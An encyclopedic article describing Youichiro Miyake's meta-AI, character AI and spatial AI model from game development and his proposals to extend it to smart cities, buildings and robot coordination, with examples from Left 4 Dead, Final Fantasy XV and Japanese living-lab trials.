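# Youichiro Miyake's proposals to extend game meta-AI to cities, buildings and robots

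## Meta-AI in games and Miyake's three-part model

In video-game development, meta-AI is software that monitors a whole game while people play it and adjusts it by directing its characters, objects and events. The term is unrelated to the company Meta. Youichiro Miyake, a Japanese game-AI developer and project professor at the University of Tokyo, has argued since 2021 that the same arrangement can serve as a model for managing cities, buildings and the robots in them.

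Miyake came to this work from the game industry. He began working on game AI in 2004, and his titles include Chrome Hounds, Demon's Souls and Armored Core V, according to Miyake (2018), *Game AI techniques from algorithmic approach to machine learning*. He was lead AI architect of Final Fantasy XV, a large role-playing game that Square Enix released in 2016, and AI technical director of Kingdom Hearts III (2019), according to the career list in Miyake (2023), *Game AI in Game Industry*. The University of Tokyo lists his field as "AI Spatiology" and his affiliation as the Interspace Research Center of its Institute of Industrial Science. He has held the university post alongside his industry job, according to the introduction to an interview in The Ghost in the Shell's *The Potential of Eastern AI* (2023).

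### Where meta-AI came from

The fullest account is Miyake's doctoral thesis, *デジタルゲームにおける人工知能の動的連携モデルとその実装* ("A dynamic cooperative model of artificial intelligence in digital games and its implementation"). He traces meta-AI back to tabletop role-playing games, where a human game master makes up the story and decides which monsters appear and when. Computer role-playing games needed a program to do that job. For years developers made do with level scripts. A level is one stage of a game and everything in it, and a level script is a list of instructions for a scene, such as rolling a rock when the player reaches a certain spot or having a character walk to a set of coordinates and speak a line. The simplest scripts run these instructions without checking how the game is going.

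Games moved to three dimensions from about 1994 and grew much larger around 2000, and scripts could no longer cover every case. Developers borrowed techniques from robotics to let characters perceive and decide for themselves, but a character that reacts well to its surroundings may still stray from the story. Open-world games made this problem worse because designers cannot know which direction the player will come from or where a fight will break out on a map tens of kilometres across. According to Miyake, the level script developed in response into meta-AI, a program that reads the state of the game and decides what to do about it.

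Miyake dates the term "meta-AI" to a 2005 talk by Will Wright, the designer of SimCity. In 2008 the zombie shooter Left 4 Dead introduced its "AI Director", which regulates the flow of enemies. In *A History of Formation of Meta AI and AI Director*, Miyake, Mizuno and Satoi (2020) describe their paper as the first attempt at a history of the two ideas, and they trace the original idea of meta-AI to games of the 1980s. They note that people use the two terms almost interchangeably, though the meanings differ. In *Research of the History and Definition of Meta-AI*, Miyake and Mizuno say that a meta-AI controls all the components of a game, while an AI Director controls only its characters. In an English-language article on Pac-Man, however, Miyake treats the two as the same thing and calls Pac-Man the first game to use it.

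The Pac-Man claim rests on the game's attack waves. Miyake's lecture slides from November 2023, *スマートシティ=メタバースと人工知能* ("Smart city = metaverse and artificial intelligence") (Miyake 2026), reproduce the timetables. In one, the monsters keep to the corners for 7 seconds, attack for 20, rest for 7, attack for 20, and then continue with 5-second rests. The waves follow the clock whatever the player does, although the number of monsters depends on how many pellets the player has eaten. Xevious (1983) is closer to the later idea of meta-AI. Its designer, Masanobu Endo, explained on television in 1987 that the program assessed the player's skill and sent stronger or weaker enemies to match. Both games are being interpreted in hindsight. Miyake and Toriumi's *Extracting AI Technologies From Past Digital Games* uses the three-part model to find such techniques in old games, whose designers built this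 function before it had a name.

### The three AIs and what passes between them

Miyake calls his model the MCS-AI dynamic cooperative model, after its three parts, meta-AI, character AI and spatial AI. He presented it in *Meta-AI, Character AI, Spatial AI Dynamic Cooperation Model in Digital Game* (2020). The thesis has the exact definitions.

Meta-AI observes the whole game, including the players, and can act on any part of it. It can command characters, change the game itself (such as its terrain or weather) or generate new content. Character AI controls one non-player character, meaning one that no human plays. It perceives the surroundings, forms a picture of the situation, chooses an action and moves the character's body. Spatial AI analyses terrain and situations, partly before the game runs and partly during play. It gives the results in simplified form to the other two AIs, which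 never work on the raw terrain data.

In Miyake's standard diagram, meta-AI sends orders to the character AIs, which send back questions and reports. Meta-AI and the character AIs both query spatial AI, which returns what the diagram labels "support", such as a route or a good position to occupy. An order can be short because the character AI decides how to carry it out.

According to Miyake, spatial AI can also send information to meta-AI without a request, and it sometimes takes control of a character directly. In Final Fantasy XV, spatial AI used "smart locations" to steer the characters in them.

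The MCS-AI model is called "dynamic" because its three AIs run continuously and exchange messages. This is why Miyake insists that each of them is autonomous, meaning that it recognises a situation, decides and acts, and does not merely perform a function on request. In the oldest arrangement, by contrast, the other AIs stop while a level script runs. In the next one, meta-AI has replaced the script, but the AI for finding routes runs only when another part calls it.

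He has kept the scheme as the technology used to implement it has changed. He wrote in the thesis that, as of March 2020, nearly all implementations used hand-written symbolic rules, because the output of learning algorithms was hard to predict and made the system unstable. His May 2026 slides for a Japanese communications ministry study group, Miyake (2026), *エージェントベースト・ソサエティ* ("Agent-based society"), show the same three boxes and the same arrows between them, but with generative AI assigned to the meta-AI, language AI to the character AI and spatial reasoning to the spatial AI.

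### From finding a route to understanding a space

Miyake coined the term "spatial AI" for an extension of the older navigation AI. Early games hardly needed navigation AI. A developer gave each character a fixed path or territory, with a rule such as "turn back five metres from the centre of the room". Such rules failed in three-dimensional stages, and Miyake recalls that characters in many games got stuck against obstacles for roughly a decade after 1994.

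Path search solved this. The game stores its ground as a network of points or a mesh of connected patches, and an algorithm called A* looks for a way through. For each point n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the path from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go, usually in a straight line. The algorithm extends the path with the smallest total first and stops when it reaches the goal.

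Developers then began to store more information in the mesh, such as labels marking a patch as snow, water or danger. Each label could make the program more or less likely to route a particular character across that patch. A creature that cannot swim then keeps away from the waterside without a rule forbidding it to go there. In a further step, developers let characters choose destinations as well as routes. The program generates candidate positions, discards those that fail some condition, and scores the rest.

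As its abilities changed, the navigation software went from a routine inside the character AI to a separate service that meta-AI could also use, and finally, in Miyake's model, to an AI that explores and analyses the space independently. He regards navigation as the key to the whole history. Once characters could cross the entire map, they had to plan further ahead, and once they roamed freely, something had to keep them following the story.

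### Final Fantasy XV

The main test of the model is Final Fantasy XV. Miyake (2020), in *大規模 デジタルゲームにおける人工知能の一般的体系と実装* ("A general system of artificial intelligence in large-scale digital games and its implementation"), describes the game's AI as meta-AI, character AI and navigation AI. The overview of his talk about the game on GDC Vault, an archive of game-developer lectures, lists the same three. In the thesis, Miyake calls the third spatial AI and writes that the team designed the game on the MCS-AI model from an early stage. However, at least the terminology seems to date from after the game.

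A meta-AI in a game of this size has to command dozens of kinds of monster, along with soldiers and the player's companions, all with different bodies and abilities. The team therefore gave every character the same top layer, a set of states that Miyake calls AI modes. Designers filled in each mode for each character with a visual tool, the AI Graph Editor, which combines two common ways of programming decisions, behaviour trees and state machines. The meta-AI specifies a mode, and the character carries it out according to its own abilities. The finished game had nine modes, which the developers implemented in 5,978 places, and 135 kinds of position query to spatial AI. Decision graphs were three layers deep for monsters and soldiers, which last seconds or minutes in a fight, and fifteen layers deep for the companions, who travel with the player for dozens of hours.

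These figures show that the parts of the model really did exchange orders and queries in a large commercial product. They do not show that the game was better or cheaper for it. On cost, Miyake offers an estimate. He takes the number of scripts S that a game would need without the model to be a sum over major, supporting and crowd characters:

S = Σ N × M × A × (1 − P)

N is the number of characters of that class, M the number of software modules each one has, A the number of times the game uses each module, and P the probability that a call repeats an earlier one. For a large game, Miyake gets S = 6,090,000. Building the three AIs takes as much work as writing 33,000 scripts, regardless of the number of characters or stages, so scripting a large game would take about 180 times as much work. For a medium-sized game, it would take about four times as much. A small game needs only 2,260 scripts,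 so building the AIs would take about fifteen times as much work as scripting. The ratios are rough because Miyake assumed round numbers for the inputs, but it is plausible that the model saves work when a game is too big to script.

He also ran a design experiment in which 26 people with game development experience read explanations of an older model or of the MCS-AI model, then proposed new ideas for Pac-Man. Ideas proposed after the MCS-AI explanation made more use of the AIs and of cooperation between them. The result is modest, since people who have just read about three cooperating AIs are likely to write about them.

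### A game director at work

Left 4 Dead shows the division of labour most clearly. A group of players fights its way through a series of rooms towards a safe area, while the director makes the pressure on them rise and fall. The phases and their lengths below come from Miyake's lecture slides, which draw on a presentation by Michael Booth of Valve, the game's developer. The split between the three AIs follows Miyake's model and may not match how Valve organised its code. The tension scores and the numbers of rooms and enemies are illustrative.

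For example, the director might score the players' tension from 0 to 100, with a target of 70. The players enter an empty office building with a score of 20. The director is in its build-up phase, so it releases enemies until the score passes 70.

The director must first determine where enemies can appear. The spatial AI has tracked the group's route and predicts where the group is heading. It rules out the rooms the players can see, because a zombie must not appear in front of them. Five rooms remain, three ahead of the group and two behind. The director picks one ahead, places six zombies there and orders them to attack.

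Each zombie's character AI then finds a target and requests a path from spatial AI. It chooses whether to come through the door or round the far side of the desks, and when to strike. If the player runs, it requests another path. The director monitors the results of these moves but does not choose them.

After a second wave, one player is badly hurt and the score reaches 74. The director holds the number of enemies steady for three to five seconds to sustain the peak, then lets it fall to a minimum and keeps it there for 30 to 45 seconds while the players head for safer ground. The score drops to 25, and the build-up begins again.

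A more skilful group might have stood at 40 after the same two waves, and the director would have kept sending enemies. Two groups of very different ability can therefore go through much the same rhythm of strain and relief while facing different numbers of zombies. The director creates that rhythm, which is not written into any zombie's program. Miyake sees a need for a meta-AI because good local decisions by every character do not by themselves produce a well-paced game.

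### What a game provides

The director can work like this because the program that runs the game also holds its entire state, and can look up the position and health of every character at any moment. Developers also label the contents of the world. A sofa in BioShock Infinite, for example, carries data that shows a character can sit on it, and where. A character AI senses only what surrounds its body, but Miyake describes a meta-AI as able to sense and act on the whole game world. In a closed world like this, the only uncertainty is what the human players will do. In the example above, tension was the only quantity the director had to guess.

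The meta-AI chooses how to achieve an aim that the game's designers have set. The player knows the official goal, such as killing the dragon or finding the treasure, but the designers decide what the player should feel along the way. In Miyake's example, a fight is meant to be exhilarating. If the player is struggling, the meta-AI can have companions help more, weaken the enemies' blows or leave an escape route open.

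A game can also be restarted. A player who dies in the office building tries again from the beginning of the stage. Developers use this for testing. The makers of Bayonetta 2 wrote an automatic player that runs through stages repeatedly in place of a human tester, and King had an AI play more than a thousand levels of its puzzle game Candy Crush to check that each matched its design. Before the Japanese company DeNA releases a new character in its board game Gyakuten Othellonia, it has programs play against each other so that it can find and change any combination that is too strong.

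## The city as an agent with a meta-AI

Japan's land ministry (2022) describes the usual kind of smart city in *国土交通省におけるスマートシティの取組* ("Smart-city initiatives at the land ministry"). Sensors and connected devices continuously gather data about the city, AI analyses the data to predict the best solution, and the city offers services on that basis.

Miyake (2021), in *Application of Digital Game AI to Smart City*, defines a smart city as one "which has its own intelligence" and proposes the MCS-AI model as a way to provide it. In his 2026 slides, by contrast, he reduces the usual smart city to two boxes, data collection and services, with San Francisco's open-data programme DataSF and Manchester's CityVerve project as examples.

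Both kinds of city use AI. Madrid and other cities already use AI-powered digital twins to simulate traffic and pollution, according to *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?* (Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar, 2026). A digital twin is a digital copy of a real place that sensors keep up to date. Planners can consult a twin and then decide for themselves, whereas in Miyake's city the AI would also decide and give orders to machines. This difference is one of degree, since some researchers already define a city's digital twin as a system for controlling the city as well as observing it. Miyake's distinctive addition is an AI that monitors the whole city and coordinates the other AIs, as meta-AI does in a game.

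### The proposals since 2021

Miyake presented the 2021 paper at the summer conference of the Digital Game Research Association's Japanese branch. That December, he and Tatsuya Ishimasa presented the idea at a civil-engineering conference, with a paper called *メタAI型スマートシティ形成の提唱* ("A proposal for meta-AI smart cities") and a small simulation.

In a May 2022 lecture at the University of Tokyo's graduate school of economics, Miyake showed a diagram of the whole scheme, with an AI that "monitors and controls the whole city" at the top. That September, in an invited talk, he predicted that the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds, would connect with smart cities and become the fastest medium for obtaining information about the real world. His *From Digital Game AI to Smart City*, in volume 12 of his institute's magazine, the UTokyo-IIS Bulletin, gives a short account in English.

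In his November 2023 lectures, Miyake showed the diagram again, with the top box relabelled the city's "intelligence (consciousness)" and a world model added beside the digital twin. He used this version on 20 May 2026 in a talk to a Japanese communications ministry study group on the future relationship between people and digital technology. His laboratory's 2026 poster has the same Japanese definition as its 2023 poster.

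### What each part of the game becomes

In the 2021 paper, meta-AI controls the city as a whole, character AI runs individual robots and drones, and spatial AI analyses the city's spaces and recognises what is happening in them. The later diagrams add intermediate AIs for traffic, districts, buildings, roads, squares and the movement of people.

| In a game | In Miyake's city |
|---|---|
| Meta-AI | An AI for the whole city |
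| Character AI | The AIs of robots, drones and digital avatars |
| Spatial AI | AIs that interpret the city's spaces and can give orders to machines there |
| The game world | The physical city |
| The game's state, held in memory | Sensor readings and a digital twin |

It is less clear who in a city corresponds to a game's players. Residents resemble players because the city exists for them and they do as they like, but Miyake's diagram lists people with drones, robots and avatars among the things that the AIs monitor and control. Whether residents are treated as players or characters matters because a game's meta-AI gives orders to characters but can influence players only by changing their surroundings.

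Miyake recognizes that a city lacks much of what a game's designers provide. In a table comparing online games with physical space, he notes that a game has a large story prepared in advance and gives every character a role from the start. For physical space, he lists the real economy, human relationships and "infinite elements" instead of a story, and "unknown" instead of a role.

The city's meta-AI must therefore get its aims from somewhere else. In the bulletin article, Miyake says it should protect residents from natural disasters and improve their lives. These aims are reasonable but much less specific than a target tension score in a zombie game. A program cannot calculate from them how many minutes of commuter delay to accept in order to close a road that might flood.

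### From sensors to action

In his 2026 slides, Miyake gives the city nearly the same architecture he uses for a single game character. Sensors supply readings, spatial AI forms a picture from them, and meta-AI makes decisions. The city then composes orders for its machines instead of movements for a body. It also has a world model and a simulation in place of the character's memory.

The city's AI directs the machines inside the city, as a game's meta-AI directs characters, and also acts for the city as a single agent in a larger environment. A game's meta-AI only directs characters, because the program creates the game's whole environment, including any weather.

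A hypothetical storm illustrates the loop, though Miyake has not described such a system. Gauges and cameras show that water in a road underpass is 12 centimetres deep and rising by 2 centimetres a minute. Spatial AI turns the readings into a description that other programs can use. If cars can pass through up to 30 centimetres of water, the underpass will be usable for another nine minutes.

The digital twin now shows the flooded underpass and the traffic approaching it. The city's AI copies this state into a game engine, the software that runs a game's world, and tries out two plans. In the first, it closes the underpass at once and sends all traffic over a nearby bridge, where a queue soon blocks the route to the hospital. In the second, it also holds some cars at traffic lights further back, and traffic on the bridge keeps moving. Meta-AI chooses the second plan. It lowers the barrier,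 changes the lights and road signs, and sends a drone to look for stranded cars. The drone's own character AI works out how to fly there.

The sensors then record what happened. If half the drivers ignore the signs, a queue forms on the bridge and appears in the twin, and the loop starts again from a situation the simulation did not predict. Unlike the zombies in Left 4 Dead, which always receive and obey the director's orders, people in a city may miss or ignore instructions, so the quality of the loop depends on how quickly the system detects its errors.

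In his 2022 lecture, Miyake proposes using sensing to keep the city's digital twin synchronised with the movements of money, goods, people and animals, and nature. The city would act on the real world through robots, AI and information displays. The four kinds of movement need different data. A camera can count pedestrians, but a city would have to get most information about money from banks and shops.

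### Why a game engine

The bulletin article gives two reasons for using a game engine. The engine is useful for simulating the world, and Miyake considers it the best visualisation tool for storing large amounts of spatial data. The second reason is fairly easy to accept, because game engines already hold large three-dimensional places, update them many times a second and let a person view them from any angle.

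The first reason needs more support. In his 2023 slides, Miyake describes scientists extracting laws from the real world and engineers implementing them as simulations in an engine. He lists the laws of physics, chemistry, biology, economics, society and intelligence, each with a matching simulation. The scheme suits physics well. For example, an engine can compute how wind moves a piece of cloth because programmers have equations for it. Nobody has equally accurate equations for how a crowd reacts to a closed station, and a game only needs its crowd to look convincing. The engine would be a good place to run a crowd model, but someone would still have to build the model and check it against real crowds.

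Miyake's answer may be a second version of the architecture, which he has shown since 2023. It combines the digital twin with a world model, a deep-learning system that learns from data how the world changes and predicts what comes next. The city learns this model from its own records and uses it to run simulations before deciding. Miyake calls this "the city dreams". Because the model learns from records, nobody would have to write down laws of society by hand. However, such a model is least reliable in situations that are rare in its data, such as major earthquakes, and disaster protection is one of the main things Miyake wants from the city's AI.

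People are also meant to use the digital copy. Miyake calls the metaverse a telescope for viewing the city, with spatial AI as the lens that gathers information, and argues that people will understand a situation better there than by visiting the place. One of his examples is a mirror world of Nara, where each of the city's famous deer would have a digital twin. In another diagram, he includes human wisdom in the loop, alongside stored information and simulation, and calls the combination a collective intelligence. This version is closer to an ordinary digital twin because people take part in the thinking.

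### The city as a body

Miyake Lab's *Linking Smart City and Metaverse by Spatial AI*, an English-language poster from 2026, says that a smart city understands its internal state "as a body" and takes care of it. The Japanese poster compares this care to the work of the autonomic nerves, digestion and the immune system. In both posters, the city also protects its residents against what comes from outside. The English text gives the atmosphere and disasters as examples, and the Japanese text names the atmosphere and things that intrude into the city.

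Miyake's 2026 slides describe a city in three layers, in which the physical city is the body, the network of AI agents is the unconscious, and the intelligence above them is the consciousness. The comparison suggests that the AI at the top should not have to adjust every lift and water pump, just as a person does not consciously control digestion. These terms need not imply that the city feels anything. Game developers had reached a similar arrangement for practical reasons, in which a director AI sets the pace of the game and each zombie finds its own path.

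Miyake says cities on the Moon and Mars will need this architecture too. The comparison with a body fits best there, since the residents of a lunar base could not breathe if the machinery failed. It fits less well in an ordinary city, because residents, unlike a body's cells, have their own plans and disagree about what the city should be doing.

### Ishimasa and Miyake's simulation

The only numerical result from Miyake's city proposal comes from his December 2021 paper with Ishimasa, which his slides summarise. In their Python simulation, each road has a level of service, and citizens gain utility, a numerical measure of benefit, when they use the road. Ishimasa and Miyake ran the simulation with and without a meta-AI, and total utility was higher with the meta-AI in every case. They caution that the size of the difference means little, because they only wanted to confirm that the meta-AI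 worked.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how a meta-AI could produce such a result. A hundred people leave a station and can walk through an arcade or down a back street. The arcade is worth 100 − n points to each of the n people in it, because crowding spoils it, and the back street is always worth 20. If everyone chooses freely, people keep entering the arcade until about 80 are inside. It is then worth only 20 points to each of them, and the total for all hundred people is 2,000. A meta-AI that sends 40 people to the arcade and 60 to the back street raises the total:

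40 × 60 + 60 × 20 = 3,600

The improvement is large, but it depends on conditions that the simulation assumes. The meta-AI has data on what each street is worth to everyone, and the 60 people on the back street stay there even though any of them would do better by turning into the arcade. All of the gain goes to the other 40, which the figure for total utility does not show. Vlasova and colleagues argue that cities should pursue efficiency gains from AI but must also ensure that people share them fairly.

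The result from 2021 is therefore weak evidence for a real meta-AI. A program that monitors and adjusts the whole system should beat no coordination, at least when the experimenters score it on the quantity it is designed to raise. A harder test would compare it with ordinary traffic management, give it incomplete information and let some citizens ignore it.

Ishimasa and Miyake planned a more realistic version. They loaded a model of the area around Shinagawa station in Tokyo into Unity, a game engine. The model came from PLATEAU, the land ministry's collection of 3D city models. PLATEAU supplied only the buildings, so they made the roads themselves. They intended to give each road a level of service, as in the Python version, and to show citizens gaining utility as they walked along it. Miyake presented this as future work in 2023 and again, with the same screenshots, in May 2026.

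### Generating cities that do not exist

In a later paper, *Leveraging Meta AI, Spatial AI, and Character AI Model for Generative Smart Cities*, Kent, Karayel and colleagues (2025) use the three AIs for a different purpose. Lee Kent and Miyake are at the University of Tokyo, and their co-authors Tolga Karayel and Tero Villman are at the University of Turku in Finland. They want a generative AI that can take a written prompt and produce a city that resembles real ones without copying any of them. Digital twins do not supply nearly enough training data, so they propose to make synthetic data by running simulated cities on the MCS-AI model.

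They start from an existing description of a city as a cyber-physical system, meaning a physical system that computers monitor and control in real time. It has six layers:

- Layer 0 is the terrain.
- Layer 1 contains physical objects, including buildings, bridges, vehicles and people.
- Layer 2 is the infrastructure that connects them, such as energy, water and waste systems.
- Layer 3 integrates those systems.
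- Layer 4 adds sensors and other information technology.
- Layer 5 holds the digital twin and its applications.

Spatial AI corresponds to layers 0 and 1, and character AI to layers 2 to 4. Anything in the city that is not terrain or a physical object gets a character AI, including a service that measures water use. This is much broader than the 2021 meaning, which covered only the AI of a robot or drone. The layers also don't separate the two types of AI cleanly, because people and vehicles are in layer 1 but have character AIs.

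Meta-AI keeps its familiar role of overseeing the simulated city, with its city-wide measurements and goals, and directing the other AIs. It also has a new role connecting the simulation to the generative model, both when the simulation produces training data and when someone enters a prompt. If someone requests a city with few cars, meta-AI changes the city's settings accordingly. The change reaches everything else because all the other agents regularly get information and direction from meta-AI.

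To make the data, the researchers would first base the agents on records from real digital twins. They would then generate terrain and buildings, fill the streets with agents and let them pursue their own goals. This can produce unscripted events. If many agents head for the same distant place, for example, they overload the transport system and others have to find another route. Meta-AI records such events in the same format as the real data, and the generative model trains on both. Once the model has produced a new city, the researchers can run the same agents in it to see how it works.

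Kent and colleagues suggest two ways to represent people. One is to use a large language model to help give each simulated person goals, memories and failings. The other is to leave individuals out and reproduce the demand they place on services, such as the number of people entering a building.

The worked example is a self-driving vehicle. Its character AI has information about what the vehicle can do, and handles emergencies such as an obstacle in the road. It sends its destination and urgency to the other two AIs and requests a route, rather than planning one itself or tracking other vehicles' destinations. Spatial AI gets the possible routes from layers 0 and 1, monitors the streets for congestion and likely collisions, and controls the flow of all the vehicles. Meta-AI adds information from layer 3, such as traffic patterns or a large event that will fill the roads nearby. The vehicle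 can take its observations from real data, synthetic data or meta-AI, so the same design could work in a simulation or on a street.

This arrangement is more centralised than Miyake's usual description suggests. He calls the MCS-AI model autonomous, distributed and cooperative, but Kent and colleagues write that everything "effectively becomes centralised" through it. The vehicle keeps its reflexes but depends on spatial AI for its route, and the example does not cover what the vehicle should do if the connection fails.

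A more basic limitation of synthetic data is that it depends on the behaviour the simulation's makers gave its agents. If simulated commuters switch to the bus more readily than real ones do, a generative model trained on the data will learn that error, however many examples the simulation produces. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that the generated data does not truly reflect reality, and warn that people may trust such forecasts too readily.

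The paper calls itself conceptual, presents no experiment, and says that empirical research must validate the model. Researchers could begin by withholding a year of traffic counts from a real city, training one model with the synthetic data and another without it, and comparing each model's predictions with the withheld counts.

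## Spatial AI in buildings and the coordination of robots

The smallest unit of Miyake's city is the smart space, a space managed by a spatial AI, such as a lobby or a public square. The spatial AI sends information about the space to the robots in it. Miyake expects a smart city to emerge when enough of these spaces connect to cover the city. Buildings are a good place to test his ideas because a single room with a few robots doesn't need a city-wide digital twin or an aim that a million residents can accept.

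### Putting knowledge in the environment

A robot normally has to measure a room with its own sensors, identify the objects in it and calculate what it can do with them. Miyake wants the room to supply much of this information, as game environments already do with objects such as the labelled sofa in BioShock Infinite.

In his 2026 slides, Miyake divides the AI embedded in an environment into three types, each with an arrow marked "control" leading to an agent:

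- A smart object is a thing, such as a door.
- A smart point is a position, such as that of the doorknob.
- A smart space is a whole area.

Suppose a robot with an arm has to get through the door. The smart object could report that the door is unlocked and opens inwards. The smart point could provide the exact place to grip, and the smart space could provide a path to the door and the positions of people in the way.

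It is easier for a door to give a robot information than to control it. Any robot that can read the right format can use the door's data, but to move a robot's arm, the door would need a model of that particular arm. Game developers avoid this difficulty because they make both the door and the character.

The basic idea is older than Miyake's proposals. Toru Yamaguchi and fellow Japanese roboticists used the name 空間知 ("spatial knowledge") for building into the surroundings the knowledge that robots and people need. Between 2009 and 2012, a project led by Norihiro Hagita developed the Ubiquitous Network Robot Platform, which gave different robots a common interface and shared databases. The project included a field experiment in a shopping mall. Miyake's proposals add a spatial AI, and a meta-AI above it.

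### Common ground

Robots from different makers can share information about a room only if they can all read it. Architect Keisuke Toyoda, a project professor at the same University of Tokyo institute as Miyake, calls his solution "common ground", a shared description of a space that people, robots and virtual agents can all use. According to the Japan Embedded Systems Technology Association, Toyoda redefined a term from Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, who used it for a foundation that human society and AI could both rely on. Toyoda's *On the common ground concept for general-purpose dynamic description of architectural urban spaces* presents common ground as a general format for describing space.

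K. Toyoda Lab's *Common Ground* explains the need for a shared format by dividing the world along two axes, physical or digital and environment or agent. Information has to pass between all four of the resulting areas, and the number of connections soon becomes unmanageable. If n kinds of system each need a direct link to every other kind, the number of links is

n(n − 1) / 2

Connecting every pair among 10 kinds of system takes 45 links, and among 40 kinds it takes 780. With a shared description, each kind needs only one link, so 40 kinds need 40 links. K. Toyoda Lab (2026) calls the growth in combinations exponential in its Japanese poster, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of kinds. That is slower than exponential growth but still a good reason to share a format.

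In Miyake's version, the spatial AI builds the common ground from prior knowledge, such as the building's plans, and from scanning and observation. Each source fills gaps in the other. For example, a scan shows a cabinet that isn't on the plans, and the plans show the wall hidden behind it. The spatial AI then shares the result with the agents in the space.

Many recent buildings have a building information model (BIM), a 3D design that also records the materials and dimensions of each part. However, a BIM mostly describes walls and equipment, while people and robots move through the empty space between them. Takahashi, Fukumoto and Kasuya (2025), engineers at the construction company Takenaka, therefore divide a building's whole volume, including the empty parts, into numbered cubes. A program can then attach data to the air in the middle of a lobby. The cubes are coarser than the original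 model but easier to search.

Miyake defines spatial reasoning as recognising a space by imagining the body moving in it, and using that to guide action. A good map alone does not provide this. In a slide comparing spatial reasoning with reasoning in language, he lists GPT and Gemini as examples for language and puts a question mark for space.

### A delivery robot in a lobby

The following example is illustrative. The building and the numbers are invented, and the decisions follow Miyake's division between the three AIs.

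A parcel has to reach an office on the third floor. The building's meta-AI decides which robot will carry it and sets a five-minute limit, but does not choose the route.

When the robot enters the lobby, the spatial AI decides what information the robot needs and sends it a map. The map's data on the walls comes from the building plans, and the position of a reception desk that staff moved last week comes from the ceiling cameras. The map also shows that the glass door to the lifts is closed, is 90 centimetres wide and can open on request. The robot is 60 centimetres wide, so its character AI decides to use the door. Its route is 24 metres long and will take 30 seconds at 0.8 metres per second. The robot requests that the door be opened, and the spatial AI decides to open it.

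Before the robot sets off, 25 visitors stop in front of the door. The robot's camera shows only the nearest few, but the ceiling cameras show the whole group. The spatial AI predicts from the behaviour of earlier groups that this one will stay for three minutes. It marks that part of the map as harder to cross, much as a game marks ground as water, and offers the robot a 64-metre route along a side corridor. The robot's character AI chooses the corridor because it takes 80 seconds, while waiting to use the door would take 210.

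A robot carrying a parcel meets a cleaning machine in a corridor too narrow for both. Each machine would do best by carrying on. The meta-AI gives the parcel priority because it has a deadline, and orders the cleaning machine to wait in an alcove. If a child runs in front of the robot, the robot decides to brake without consulting either of the other AIs.

The spatial AI could also make the decision about the crowd. In Miyake Lab's poster, it can give orders to the AIs and machines in its space, so it could send the robot down the corridor. That would be simpler with many robots, but it makes a wrong prediction harder to correct. If the visitors leave after 20 seconds, a robot that has been given the reason for its change of route can detect that the door is clear and ask for a new route, while a robot that only follows orders will continue down the corridor until the spatial AI detects the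 change.

### The SSCP paper

Miyake and Toyoda combined their ideas in a seven-page paper for the 2023 IEEE International Smart Cities Conference, which they wrote with Takashi Kasuya of Takenaka, Akihiko Hyodo and Masashi Seiki. *Proposal for the Implementation of Spatial Common Ground and Spatial AI* proposes to implement both with the SSCP ("Spatial Simulation-based Cyber-Physical") model.

The SSCP model uses a simulation of the space to connect the physical place with computers. Miyake's 2026 slides do not use the term SSCP, but they include an architecture that fits the model. The spatial AI in this architecture communicates with agents in both the physical space and its digital twin, "imagines" the space, and predicts what will happen there.

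The paper's title presents the model as a proposal, so it is not evidence that the model has worked in a building. The simulation most needs testing. Researchers could give one group of robots a live map and another group the same map with predictions, then compare their journey times and how often they have to stop. If the two groups did equally well, the common ground would be useful but the simulation would add little.

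### The Common Ground Living Lab

Such tests could already be run at the Common Ground Living Lab in Osaka, which opened partially in December 2020 and fully in July 2021. It consists of a shared office and an experiment room with cameras and sensors. A digital copy of the room runs in a game engine. The Osaka Chamber of Commerce and Industry and five companies, including Hitachi, formed the lab's management committee. Hitachi describes the lab's aim as a space where people can take part in society free from geographic, linguistic and physical constraints.

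Making the digital copy took more work than its builders expected. In a case study, Silicon Studio (2023), the computer-graphics company that prepared the copy, reports that converting the lab's BIM data for the building to a game engine could remove information about materials. The original data also did not describe how surfaces look under different lighting. The company's artists corrected more than 400 places by hand. Much of this work concerned appearance, which matters less to robots than to people, but materials do matter to robots because a laser sensor can miss a glass wall. A building's plans are therefore a useful start for common ground, but someone has to adapt them.

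The lab also hosted a test of whether such data could guide an electric wheelchair. Takenaka, Hitachi and gluon (2022) announced that the trial would begin that November in the lab and its grounds. A self-driving wheelchair normally has to travel through an area first to map it, and needs many sensors to be safe outdoors. The companies wanted to avoid the mapping trip and use fewer sensors by joining the building's BIM data to the land ministry's PLATEAU model. Takenaka and the design firm gluon combined the models, Hitachi built the digital twin and ran the driving trial, and Toyoda's laboratory cooperated.

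The land ministry's technical report, MLIT (2023), lists what the trial was meant to check, including whether the wheelchair could drive itself and whether directions displayed over a camera image would appear in the right place. These checks mainly test the map's accuracy. They would not show whether a spatial AI can make good decisions about a crowd.

### A wheelchair without obstacle sensors

*Introduction of "Common Ground," with a Case Study* (Yamagishi, 2024) describes how Hitachi went further at its research site in Kokubunji, near Tokyo. Ceiling-mounted cameras and light sensors monitor a room containing an electric wheelchair that cannot detect obstacles itself. When someone raises a hand, the wheelchair travels to that person. If a person or object blocks the way, it stops and takes another route. The shared system combines the sensor data into a 3D description and calculates the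 route from it.

This directly demonstrates that a room can do the sensing for a robot. The wheelchair has much less independence than Miyake's character AI normally has, since it follows a route it did not choose. The delay between sensing and movement then matters, because at 0.8 metres per second, a half-second delay lets the wheelchair travel 40 centimetres before it can respond to a new obstacle. If the connection fails altogether, the wheelchair's only safe response is to stop.

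Atsuko Bandou, a designer at Hitachi, argues that sharing sensor data lowers the cost and power use of each robot, because no robot needs many sensors or much computing power. The saving depends on how many robots use the room. If ceiling sensors cost as much as the sensors for ten robots, they save money only when more than ten robots can do without their own. Bandou also suggests simulating a fire's smoke and the occupants' behavior together to help plan evacuations.

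Toyoda's laboratory has used the same approach to connect people in different places. In fiscal 2022, according to the Institute of Industrial Science's *Common Ground Project*, researchers linked a site in Osaka with the institute in Tokyo and displayed the positions and movements of several people at both. The laboratory's system combines data from several sensors to find a person's skeleton and generates an avatar from it. In one experiment, participants saw the avatars of people elsewhere alongside 3D artworks. These experiments tested a shared description for people at a distance and did not test the coordination of robots.

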